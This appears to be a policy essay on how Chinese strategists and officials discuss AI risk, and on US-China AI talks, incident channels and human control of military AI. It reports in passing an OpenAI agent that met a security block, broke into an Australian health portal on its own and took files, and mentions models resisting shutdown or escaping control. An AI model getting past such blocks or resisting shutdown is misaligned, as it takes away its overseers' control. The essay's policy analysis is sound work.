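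Xiao Junyong mentions data breaches as a consumer problem, not as espionage. Espionage is a poor subject for an essay about cooperation because both governments spy and intend to continue.

**Foreign monopoly** needs little translation. Chen's attack on technology controls closely resembles Fu Ying's complaint about "geopolitical interference".

Chen's social governance category covers opaque algorithms, manipulated training data, misuse of personal information and the difficulty of assigning responsibility for a machine's decisions. Chen adds that existing laws lag behind the technology. Much of this would fit in a European policy paper, and Sun Chenghao and Xiao Junyong raise similar points in English. Chen leaves out unemployment here, although Sun and Xiao Qian both propose it as a subject for dialogue.

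Accounts of **warfare** differ most between the two audiences. Chen writes that whoever uses algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. His example is the American and Israeli war against Iran, where he says AI was moving from a supporting role to a key one. In discussing this risk, he doesn't mention accidents or unintended escalation, which are Qi Haotian's main concerns. That same month, China's deputy ambassador to the UN, Sun Lei, urged governments to approach military AI cautiously and avoid miscalculation and an arms race, according to NDTV's *Explained*. Pursuing military AI is compatible with fearing accidents, and China says in its official papers that it does both, but foreigners mostly hear about the fear of accidents.

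### What Chen leaves out

The six risks include neither loss of control nor biological misuse, and Thorbecke notes that the article doesn't mention human extinction. Biological misuse is one of Xiao's two starting points, so its absence is almost as striking as that of loss of control.

Chen's job partly explains his list. He runs an intelligence service, and an American spy chief would probably also fill a list with foreign enemies. The regulator that manages *China Cyberspace* published his article, which does not list loss of control among the dangers, on a Sunday. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* reports that the regulator issued the new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework the next day. That document includes loss of control and describes models that resist being shut down.

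Chen's remedies also suggest a different order of priorities from the English essays. In the summary by Singapore's *Lianhe Zaobao*, he starts with the Party's overall leadership, followed by coordination between agencies, a monitoring platform, domestic research on chips and software, and better laws. International cooperation, the central theme of Xiao's and Sun's essays, comes last.

### The Qiushi essay

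The essay in *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Party's theory journal, is much closer to what the strategists write in English. The essay, *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, appeared on 16 November 2026 under the name Qing Yuan (青原), which may be a pen name.

Qing writes that frontier models already show "signs of breaking free from human constraints". Qing adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (*zhineng baofa*, 智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and there could even be "major safety risks that threaten human survival".

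The warning takes up a single sentence, but its surroundings are revealing. In the same paragraph, Qing describes:

- faked recordings of politicians that spread across borders
- AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems in several cities in 2026
- military systems that shorten decisions until an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict

Qing concludes that no country can handle these dangers alone. Dong, Xiao and Qi make each of these points to Americans. The match isn't complete, since biological misuse is missing here too, and Qing gives a long paragraph to the gap between rich and poor countries, which gets far less attention in essays written for Washington. Citing the World Bank, Qing says that a few developed countries have 87 percent of large AI models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital.

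According to Jacques Thibodeau's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan considers the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Thibodeau cautions that the essay may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it doesn't call for slowing down. Thibodeau adds that some Chinese readers understand *zhineng baofa* as a looser "burst" of intelligence, not the theory that AI will improve itself faster and faster.

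Under either translation, the sentence says that AI could develop unexpected goals and threaten humanity. Qing does seem to have had self-improvement in mind, since the essay says elsewhere that advanced agents already show signs of "continuous self-evolution".

It is harder to tell whether the passage reflects policy. An article in *Qiushi* carries more weight than a scholar's essay, but it isn't a policy decision, and outsiders don't know which officials approved this sentence. NDTV reports that an expert commentary on the cyberspace regulator's website had already said that preventing loss of control meant guarding against threats to human survival. *Qiushi* is a more prominent outlet, and its editors seem to have been comfortable with the passage, because they included it in a shorter version of the article on the journal's website on 27 November.

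Qing's remedies don't match the scale of the warning. Qing calls for laws, monitoring and emergency response to keep AI under human control, as Xi had in July, but recommends starting international cooperation with "low-sensitivity" subjects like climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. These wouldn't help much with a model that had escaped its developers. Qing argues that small projects build trust for harder ones, which is possible, but this assumes there is plenty of time.

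The essay also blames "individual countries" for treating too much of AI as a security matter and for repeatedly imposing export controls. Qing says this has made it difficult to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. Chinese readers therefore get the same two claims as foreign readers, that AI is a danger to everyone and that American policy prevents people from dealing with it.

### Other warnings for Chinese readers

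Zeng Yi's interview with Peng Fei, in which he recommends slowing down, appeared in Chinese for a domestic audience before it appeared in English. *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, ran it on 9 January 2026 under a headline about why the world is paying attention to superintelligence. *China Daily* published excerpts in English a month later.

In July the same newspaper interviewed Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. The interview, which Pekingnology translated, covered AI's risks and its challenge to human agency. The interviewer also asked why some countries are more pessimistic about AI than others.

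Scientists provide many more examples. Logogram examined the views of Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, three of the most vocal Chinese scientists on AI safety, partly because Western media had paid them less attention than others. Huang and Zhou head state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has also translated Chinese writing about loss of control of AI in its Interpret: China series. Translators choose what to translate, so these collections show that the concern exists in Chinese but not how widespread it is.

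Ordinary Chinese readers have heard the American warnings too. On 10 September 2026 Guangming Online, a state news site, carried a *Global Times* report, translated by Cowhig, in which three Anthropic researchers said that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The headline called this a "doomsday warning". But three days later, *Global Times* attacked the plan for a slowdown put forward by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

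Much of the response in China's technology industry is hostile. According to Minval Politika, Tsinghua researcher Jie Cai said the industry often ignores talk of catastrophe because it thinks AI is at an early stage. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* found Chinese internet users dismissing Amodei's warnings as tired alarmism. Outlets including state-owned Yicai gave sympathetic coverage to the blog post in which DeepSeek's Liu Shengyu attacked Anthropic.

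*People's Daily* also publishes views like Chen's. An article in June 2026 called AI a "key variable" in national security and quoted Xi on the need to prevent its potential risks and protect the interests of the people and the country. In the same year, the newspaper published claims that superintelligence might be impossible to control and that China must master AI to stay secure.

### Emergency planning

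Domestic plans are better evidence than articles, because officials have to act on them and foreigners are not their main audience. China's 2025 national emergency plan put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* concludes that Chinese officials probably think AI could soon cause mass casualties.

That goes too far, because an emergency plan can group very different events together if the same officials would respond to them. The plan's AI incidents might also include a large data leak or a wave of deepfakes, since *anquan* is a broad term. Still, officials had no obvious diplomatic reason to add AI to a domestic plan, so its inclusion suggests they expect serious accidents or attacks of some kind.

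### The Geneva talks of May 2024

The most direct evidence of how Chinese officials behave with Americans comes from the two governments' first meeting on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American participants say their Chinese counterparts treated runaway AI as an academic question and turned the discussion to export controls.

Beijing's account is more positive, but it agrees on the second point. China's foreign ministry described the meeting as in-depth, professional and constructive, and said that both sides recognised AI's risks as well as its opportunities. It also said that China had stated its firm position on American restrictions. The White House said that American officials had raised the misuse of AI, including by China.

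The American account may be unfair to the Chinese delegation, since people who organised a disappointing meeting have a reason to blame the other side. Even if it is accurate, raising export controls doesn't prove the delegates were indifferent to safety. Diplomats routinely use one meeting for several purposes, and the controls were among Beijing's main grievances about AI.

The word "academic" is more informative. In May 2024, China had not yet published its AI Safety Governance Framework, and the first version, released that September, listed escape from human control last among its risks. The delegates' attitude in Geneva was therefore closer to what officials told Chinese readers at the time than to what Fu had been telling foreigners since 2019.

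The Geneva talks are now weak evidence of official views. Xi has since spoken of preventing loss of control. American media also reported that unexpected behaviour by AI systems was one of three AI topics on the agenda for the May 2026 summit, though The Wire China notes that neither government had confirmed this. Chinese officials may have changed their minds as AI models improved. They may also have learned what Americans wanted to discuss, since American experts such as Kelly and colleagues have openly tried to make loss of control a common cause with China.

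### Sincere, strategic or selective?

There are three common ways to understand the strategists' English essays.

The strategists may be describing dangers that they and many officials really fear. The Chinese-language warnings are the best support for this reading. Zeng and Qing told readers at home that AI might escape control, and the framework describes that danger in a guide for Chinese companies. If the strategists had invented the worry for foreigners, no one would have needed to repeat it in Chinese.

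But Chen's list and the refusal to slow down suggest that officials can sincerely worry about runaway AI and still care more about Party rule, cyberattacks and catching up with the United States.

Talk of shared danger may be meant to make American export controls look irresponsible and so get them loosened. The complaint about controls came up in Geneva, and Fu, Xiao and Qing make it alongside their warnings. The *Qiushi* essay could also have been a signal to Washington, because it appeared three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and American analysts read the journal closely.

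This reading does not easily explain why the strategists and officials emphasise loss of control. An American convinced that AI could threaten human survival might want China to have fewer chips, not more. Someone who only wanted the chip controls lifted would do better to stress AI's benefits for medicine and trade. Beijing also has not made every agreement depend on lifting them, since they were in force when Xi and President Biden issued their November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

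The authors may believe what they write but leave out whatever would make foreigners unwilling to keep talking. This best explains the contents of the essays, which present political security as a matter of disinformation, barely mention espionage, and discuss the risk of accidents instead of military advantage.

Some of these strategists openly favor starting with topics that are easy to agree on. *Governing AI before it governs us* (Jia and Wang, 2026), a *China Daily* essay, recommends beginning with technical safety standards because they are "the lowest common denominator among states". Xiao and Sun look for the least sensitive topics, and Qing recommends the same approach to Chinese readers. Dong's essay on who defines AI risk, which the Philippines' *Inquirer* also seems to have run as *AI's greatest risk* (2025), goes further and counts China among those who choose a definition that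 suits them.

What Chinese scholars leave out when writing for Americans does not show whether they are sincere. A scholar who fears an AI accident would avoid mentioning Party rule, and so would one who only wanted cheaper chips. American writers are selective too, since few of them begin an appeal to Beijing by explaining how AI could help the United States win a war over Taiwan.

The sincere and the bargaining readings predict different behaviour in some situations, and these would be the most useful evidence:

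| If this happened | Sincere concern predicts | A bid to loosen restrictions predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Washington relaxed its chip controls | Chinese safety proposals continue | The proposals fade |
| Washington tightened them | Work on the gravest risks goes on | China suspends it |
| A Chinese model escaped from a test | Beijing warns other governments | Beijing stays silent or asks for something in return |
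| A Chinese laboratory tried to build self-improving AI | Regulators inspect it and might delay it | They leave it alone |

Internal documents would help to measure how selective the English essays are. If confidential instructions to officials ranked loss of control near the top, the essays would be a fair guide to official priorities. If the instructions ranked risks more as Chen's article does, the essays would be accurate about some of Beijing's fears but misleading about how Beijing ranks them.

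The test involving a Chinese laboratory may come soon. Thibodeau reports that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Qing's warning about an intelligence explosion describes what could go wrong with such a project. If regulators required independent safety tests before Zhipu could proceed, and were prepared to stop it, they would be making a real sacrifice to reduce that danger. By contrast, an ordinary content review would mostly check whether the model respected political security.

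## What do they ask governments to do, and what has been adopted?

The strategists warn of accidental war and runaway AI, but their proposals are modest. They mostly want the two governments to name officials who can call each other, put a few targets off limits, keep humans in charge of the most dangerous weapons, and agree on definitions. By early December 2026, Beijing and Washington had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and the American side said the two presidents had also reached an understanding on military decisions. Neither government had publicly explained how the channel or the understanding would work.

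### Whom to call, and what to say

Xiao suggests starting with AI emergency contact points in each country's relevant agencies, so that officials know which office to call on the other side. The reasons she gives for calling include major safety accidents, unexpected behaviour by a frontier model, serious AI-enabled cyberattacks, failures in critical infrastructure and newly discovered vulnerabilities. She hopes the contact points will grow into a proper crisis mechanism as the dialogue matures. They need no treaty or inspectors, which makes them among the easiest confidence-building measures to set up.

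A phone number doesn't settle what the two officials should tell each other. Qi has thought hardest about that, and he wants the channel to do very little. The officials would not try to solve the crisis or settle who was to blame. They would only establish whether an AI-related anomaly is real, local, degraded, spoofed (faked by someone) or spreading. His template for a quick exchange has five items:

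- the time window
- the affected sector
- how confident the sender is about who or what caused the anomaly
- signs that someone may have faked it
- steps taken to stop it spreading

In a hypothetical case, an American company's test agent gets into a Chinese port's computers. Washington tells Beijing that the intrusion began between one and three in the morning, that it affects port logistics, and that the agent is the likely cause. It adds that nothing suggests a fake and that the company cut off the agent's servers at 4.10. Chinese engineers can check the last claim by seeing whether the intrusion stopped at that time. A deliberate attacker could stop then too, but the intrusion would at least be over.

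Qi is right to leave blame for later, since an investigation may take weeks and a panic could develop within hours. His third item still partly involves blame, but a government could answer it with "low confidence" and send the other items.

Just before the September summit, two of Xiao's colleagues at CISS added practical requirements in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Sun Chenghao wanted the governments to identify responsible departments, specify which incidents require notification and hold regular discussions between officials and technical experts. Zhou Bo wanted clear conditions for making contact.

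### Targets to leave alone

Xiao also wants the two governments to identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and explore voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber operations they consider unacceptable. Such a list might rule out attacks on hospitals, power grids or nuclear command networks.

A list could restrain governments and also help them interpret accidents. If both governments had renounced attacks on hospitals and an AI system then shut one down, the victim would have more reason to suspect criminals or a malfunction. But a government that broke its promise could take advantage of that assumption. Yang Song and Zhang Huyue point out in *Lianhe Zaobao* that uncertainty about intent can give deliberate attackers cover.

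They cite a precedent from 2015, when Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial gain. Security companies then traced far fewer attacks to groups in China. But analysts noted that the decline had begun before the agreement, and it may also have reflected a reorganisation of China's military and cyber agencies. The precedent is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the agreement caused the decline.

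Infrastructure would be harder to protect than trade secrets. According to China-US Focus, General Timothy Haugh, then head of US Cyber Command, said that Volt Typhoon and other hacking groups linked to China sought ways to disrupt foreign military intervention in a conflict involving China. If he was right, protecting infrastructure would require Beijing to give up part of a war plan, and Washington presumably has plans of its own. The words "AI-enabled" add another difficulty, because power station engineers may be unable to tell after a blackout whether the intruder used AI. A ban on attacking certain targets with any tool would be easier to apply.

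### Human control beyond nuclear weapons

The governments have already accepted that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Xiao and colleagues' collection, Sun proposes extending this principle to more countries, beginning with Britain, France and Russia, and to more weapons. He describes the additional weapons only as "other strategic systems with high deterrence potential" and leaves their definition to unofficial talks. Long-range conventional missiles and anti-satellite weapons are plausible candidates.

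Extending the rule of human control from nuclear launches to missile defence would change what it means. A nuclear launch is a single decision made by very few people, but a missile defence system may have only seconds to fire, so nobody can approve each shot. Human control could then only mean that a commander sets the system's rules in advance and can switch it off.

### Liu Chong's levels

Liu Chong, of the state-affiliated think tank CICIR, argued in late September 2026, just after the Washington summit, that AI changes too quickly for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous. He would replace abstract red lines with a system that raises or lowers the level of response as the risk changes. This summary of his argument comes from the South Korean news agency Newspim, which cites the *South China Morning Post*.

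The two countries would first need a common language for risk, which governments, companies and researchers could all use. Liu wants shared answers to three questions:

- How much independent action by an AI system is dangerous?
- Which kinds of model behaviour count as security incidents?
- At what point should developers slow or stop training because the risk has grown?

Fu Ying and Xiao Qian warn about loss of control but don't discuss a joint slowdown. Liu, who works closer to the state, wants the two countries to agree on when a joint slowdown would be necessary, though he doesn't say that one is needed now.

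A system with three levels still needs two boundaries, and somebody has to decide when a model crosses each. But crossing a lower boundary would have milder consequences. A government that would never admit to breaching a red line might admit to reaching level two, if all that followed was more testing. However, with levels a government can go on adjusting its response indefinitely, while with a red line it has at least made clear where it promised to stop. Sun's search for red lines makes more sense for nuclear command, which changes slowly.

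Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, does use the phrase "red lines" in an essay in HK01, a Hong Kong news site. Li applies it to how fiercely countries compete, so the essay doesn't contradict Liu. Li also proposes that the two countries notify each other of major incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together.

Liu would keep all this separate from technological rivalry. Neither country would have to share core technology or model parameters, or adopt the other's industrial policy. But he asks American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because many of their best models are closed. This is only partly fair, because although anyone can test an open Chinese model, no one can tell from its published weights what went wrong during training.

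CISS and Brookings have worked on vocabulary for years, and according to Xiao and colleagues, each has published three reports on AI terms. Separate glossaries let the two sides see where they differ without either conceding. For example, the CISS entry for "loss of control" includes some dangers that Americans would call misuse. The meaning of "frontier AI model" is also unsettled. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expected the two sides to try to define it in the first official talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

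Liu is asking for more than a glossary, because even with a perfect definition of "loss of control," officials wouldn't know whether an agent that disabled its shutdown program had reached level two or level three.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

The Geneva meeting in May 2024 was unproductive, but that November Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, calls this their first substantive joint statement on AI and national security (*China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, 2026). Qi misdates it to December. Asia Society says the statement was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries in mid-2026, and that the Geneva channel had not survived the change of American administration.

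Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart intergovernmental talks on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said meetings could begin within four to eight weeks and would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The meetings began much later. Quartz (2026) reported in July that China was still deciding which ministries to send and wanted technical rather than political talks.

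On 20 September Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out chip export controls. Within a week the presidents met in Washington, and both governments announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue, with the dialogue's next exchange due in November.

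The United States and China used different names for their AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and China's State Council announcing an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Yet the White House had said that the two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference is harmless as long as everyone knows the terms mean the same thing, but it doesn't help the two governments develop a common language.

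Accounts also conflict on whether the channel is operating yet. Kevin Rudd, the global president of Asia Society, told China's state broadcaster CCTV in a programme published on 5 October that he understood it was already running. In mid-November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cited Reuters sources who said it was not, and that the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Rudd may have meant those contacts. The Reuters account is safer to rely on because it is later and comes from people briefed on the preparations.

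In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Then, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including remote access through data centres abroad. Xiao had asked governments to avoid this kind of step just before a dialogue.

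Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said this applied to "any military decisions" that AI makes, but in the same interview he also referred more narrowly to "major military actions" and a "major military operation". The first wording would cover a drone choosing a target, but the other two probably wouldn't.

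"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima statement. CCTV described a CNN report about an American patrol on the high seas that prepared to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. An analyst had used a chatbot that misidentified the cargo, and an officer discovered the mistake just before the operation began. Humans were involved both when the mistake entered the intelligence report and when it was caught.

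The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says more broadly that AI should always remain under human control. According to Thibodeau, Trump said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". But in Shenzhen, Trump also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

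At the start of December 2026, the two governments had in writing a sentence about nuclear weapons and a promise of a channel, which was not working when Reuters last described it. They also had an oral understanding, for which the source is Bessent's account. Both governments had scheduled an exchange for November, but neither AsiaOne nor VOA mentions a formal session of the SI Dialogue in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

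### Resemblance and influence

Several outcomes look like things the strategists asked for:

| Proposal | Closest official outcome | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency contact points (Xiao) | Incident channel, September 2026 | Publicly named offices and a working system |
| A channel that only clarifies anomalies (Qi) | The same channel | A published template or limits on its purpose |
| Human control beyond nuclear weapons (Sun) | Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent describes it | A written text and a definition of "major" |
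| Technical exchange on testing (Xiao) | An American aim for the dialogue | A published result |
| "Negative lists" for cyber operations (Xiao) | No announced agreement | The lists |
| Shared risk terms and response levels (Liu) | No announced agreement | Common terms, starting with AI or SI |
| No new restrictions just before talks (Xiao) | New American chip rules three days before Shenzhen | Restraint |

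The strategists did not necessarily bring about these outcomes. Washington proposed the alert system, as ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) also reports. The idea wasn't new, since an earlier essay in China-US Focus had raised an "AI Incidents Hotline" and the Cold War offered an obvious precedent. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy work, told CCTV that his company had also discussed something like a "red telephone".

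Officials could also have influenced the strategists. Xiao published her contact points in September, after officials had spent months preparing for talks, and her centre does commissioned research for ministries, so she may have been describing what she knew to be possible. An unusual detail that appeared first in an essay and then in an official document would be better evidence of a strategist's influence. For example, if the two governments adopted a form with Qi's five items, he would have a strong claim to have shaped it.

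### Who has to report, and when

Triolo told VOA that both countries would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. Without these reports, a government might not know there was an accident to warn its rival about.

CCTV reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent gathering medical data met a security block, got into an Australian government health portal on its own, took internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed only during a review in August and told Australia by email on 10 September. If the portal had been Chinese, a hotline between Washington and Beijing would have been useless all summer. A legal duty to report could have shortened the delay after the August review, but not the weeks before it, when nobody was watching closely enough to notice.

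American experts disagree about the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

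Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, sorts incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI, and says both leaders should quickly hear about any that involve nuclear command. The near-boarding of the merchant ship fits neither category, because it was an honest mistake in ordinary military use. An agreement that covered only those two categories would therefore leave out the kind of error that Qi and Xiao fear most.

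A very low reporting threshold would overwhelm the channel. The World Internet Conference puts the number of AI incidents and hazards in the media in 2025 at about 4,600, or about 13 a day worldwide. But if governments reported only disasters, officials would know less about how often a rival's AI fails by itself and would be more likely to mistake a failure for an attack. Governments could avoid both problems by sending monthly summaries of minor incidents and calling about serious ones.

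Notifying a rival about a software flaw also reveals that the flaw exists. Triolo says that whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

### People who know and people who decide

Xiao's "expertise-authority gap" is a practical problem for anyone answering the phone. The engineers who can explain an agent's actions work for companies, while the officials who can reassure a foreign government may never have seen the agent's logs. The delegations in Geneva were also mismatched. According to Brookings, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

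The present arrangement strongly favors political authority over technical expertise. Treasury Secretary Bessent and his counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, who oversees economic policy, can reach their presidents quickly, but neither could tell a malfunction from an attack without help. Their contacts may not continue after they leave their posts. Trump, who has two years left in office, told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

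Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps within existing AI safety institutions. They would need authority to demand information from a company at short notice, because a company that has just lost control of an agent has a strong incentive to play the problem down. They would also need permission to send basic facts abroad before senior officials approved a full account. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

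### Chris McGuire's doubts

VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. On this view, the United States won't share its advantage, and China won't accept limits that preserve it. McGuire also argues for blocking China's access to the most advanced technology, in the Financial Times' *China's own Mythos is coming*.

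He accepts that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. His American critics disagree with him mainly about the value of small steps. Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would settle for a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home. R. David Edelman, of the Brookings team, says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the unofficial talks have always depended on mutual interest rather than trust.

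McGuire's argument is strong against the more ambitious proposals, because a country that hopes to win has good reason to keep its cyber weapons off a negative list and to reject a shared rule for stopping training. It is weaker against an incident channel, which slows neither country down. Bessent made the same distinction when he said competition had "nothing to do" with the Shenzhen understanding. If that understanding holds, it goes a little beyond the September results, which McGuire thought might be near the limit.

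Stricter chip controls wouldn't remove the need for the channel either. They might delay a Chinese model as dangerous as Mythos, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian portal were American. If the next such agent enters a Chinese network, Washington will need Beijing to respond when it calls.
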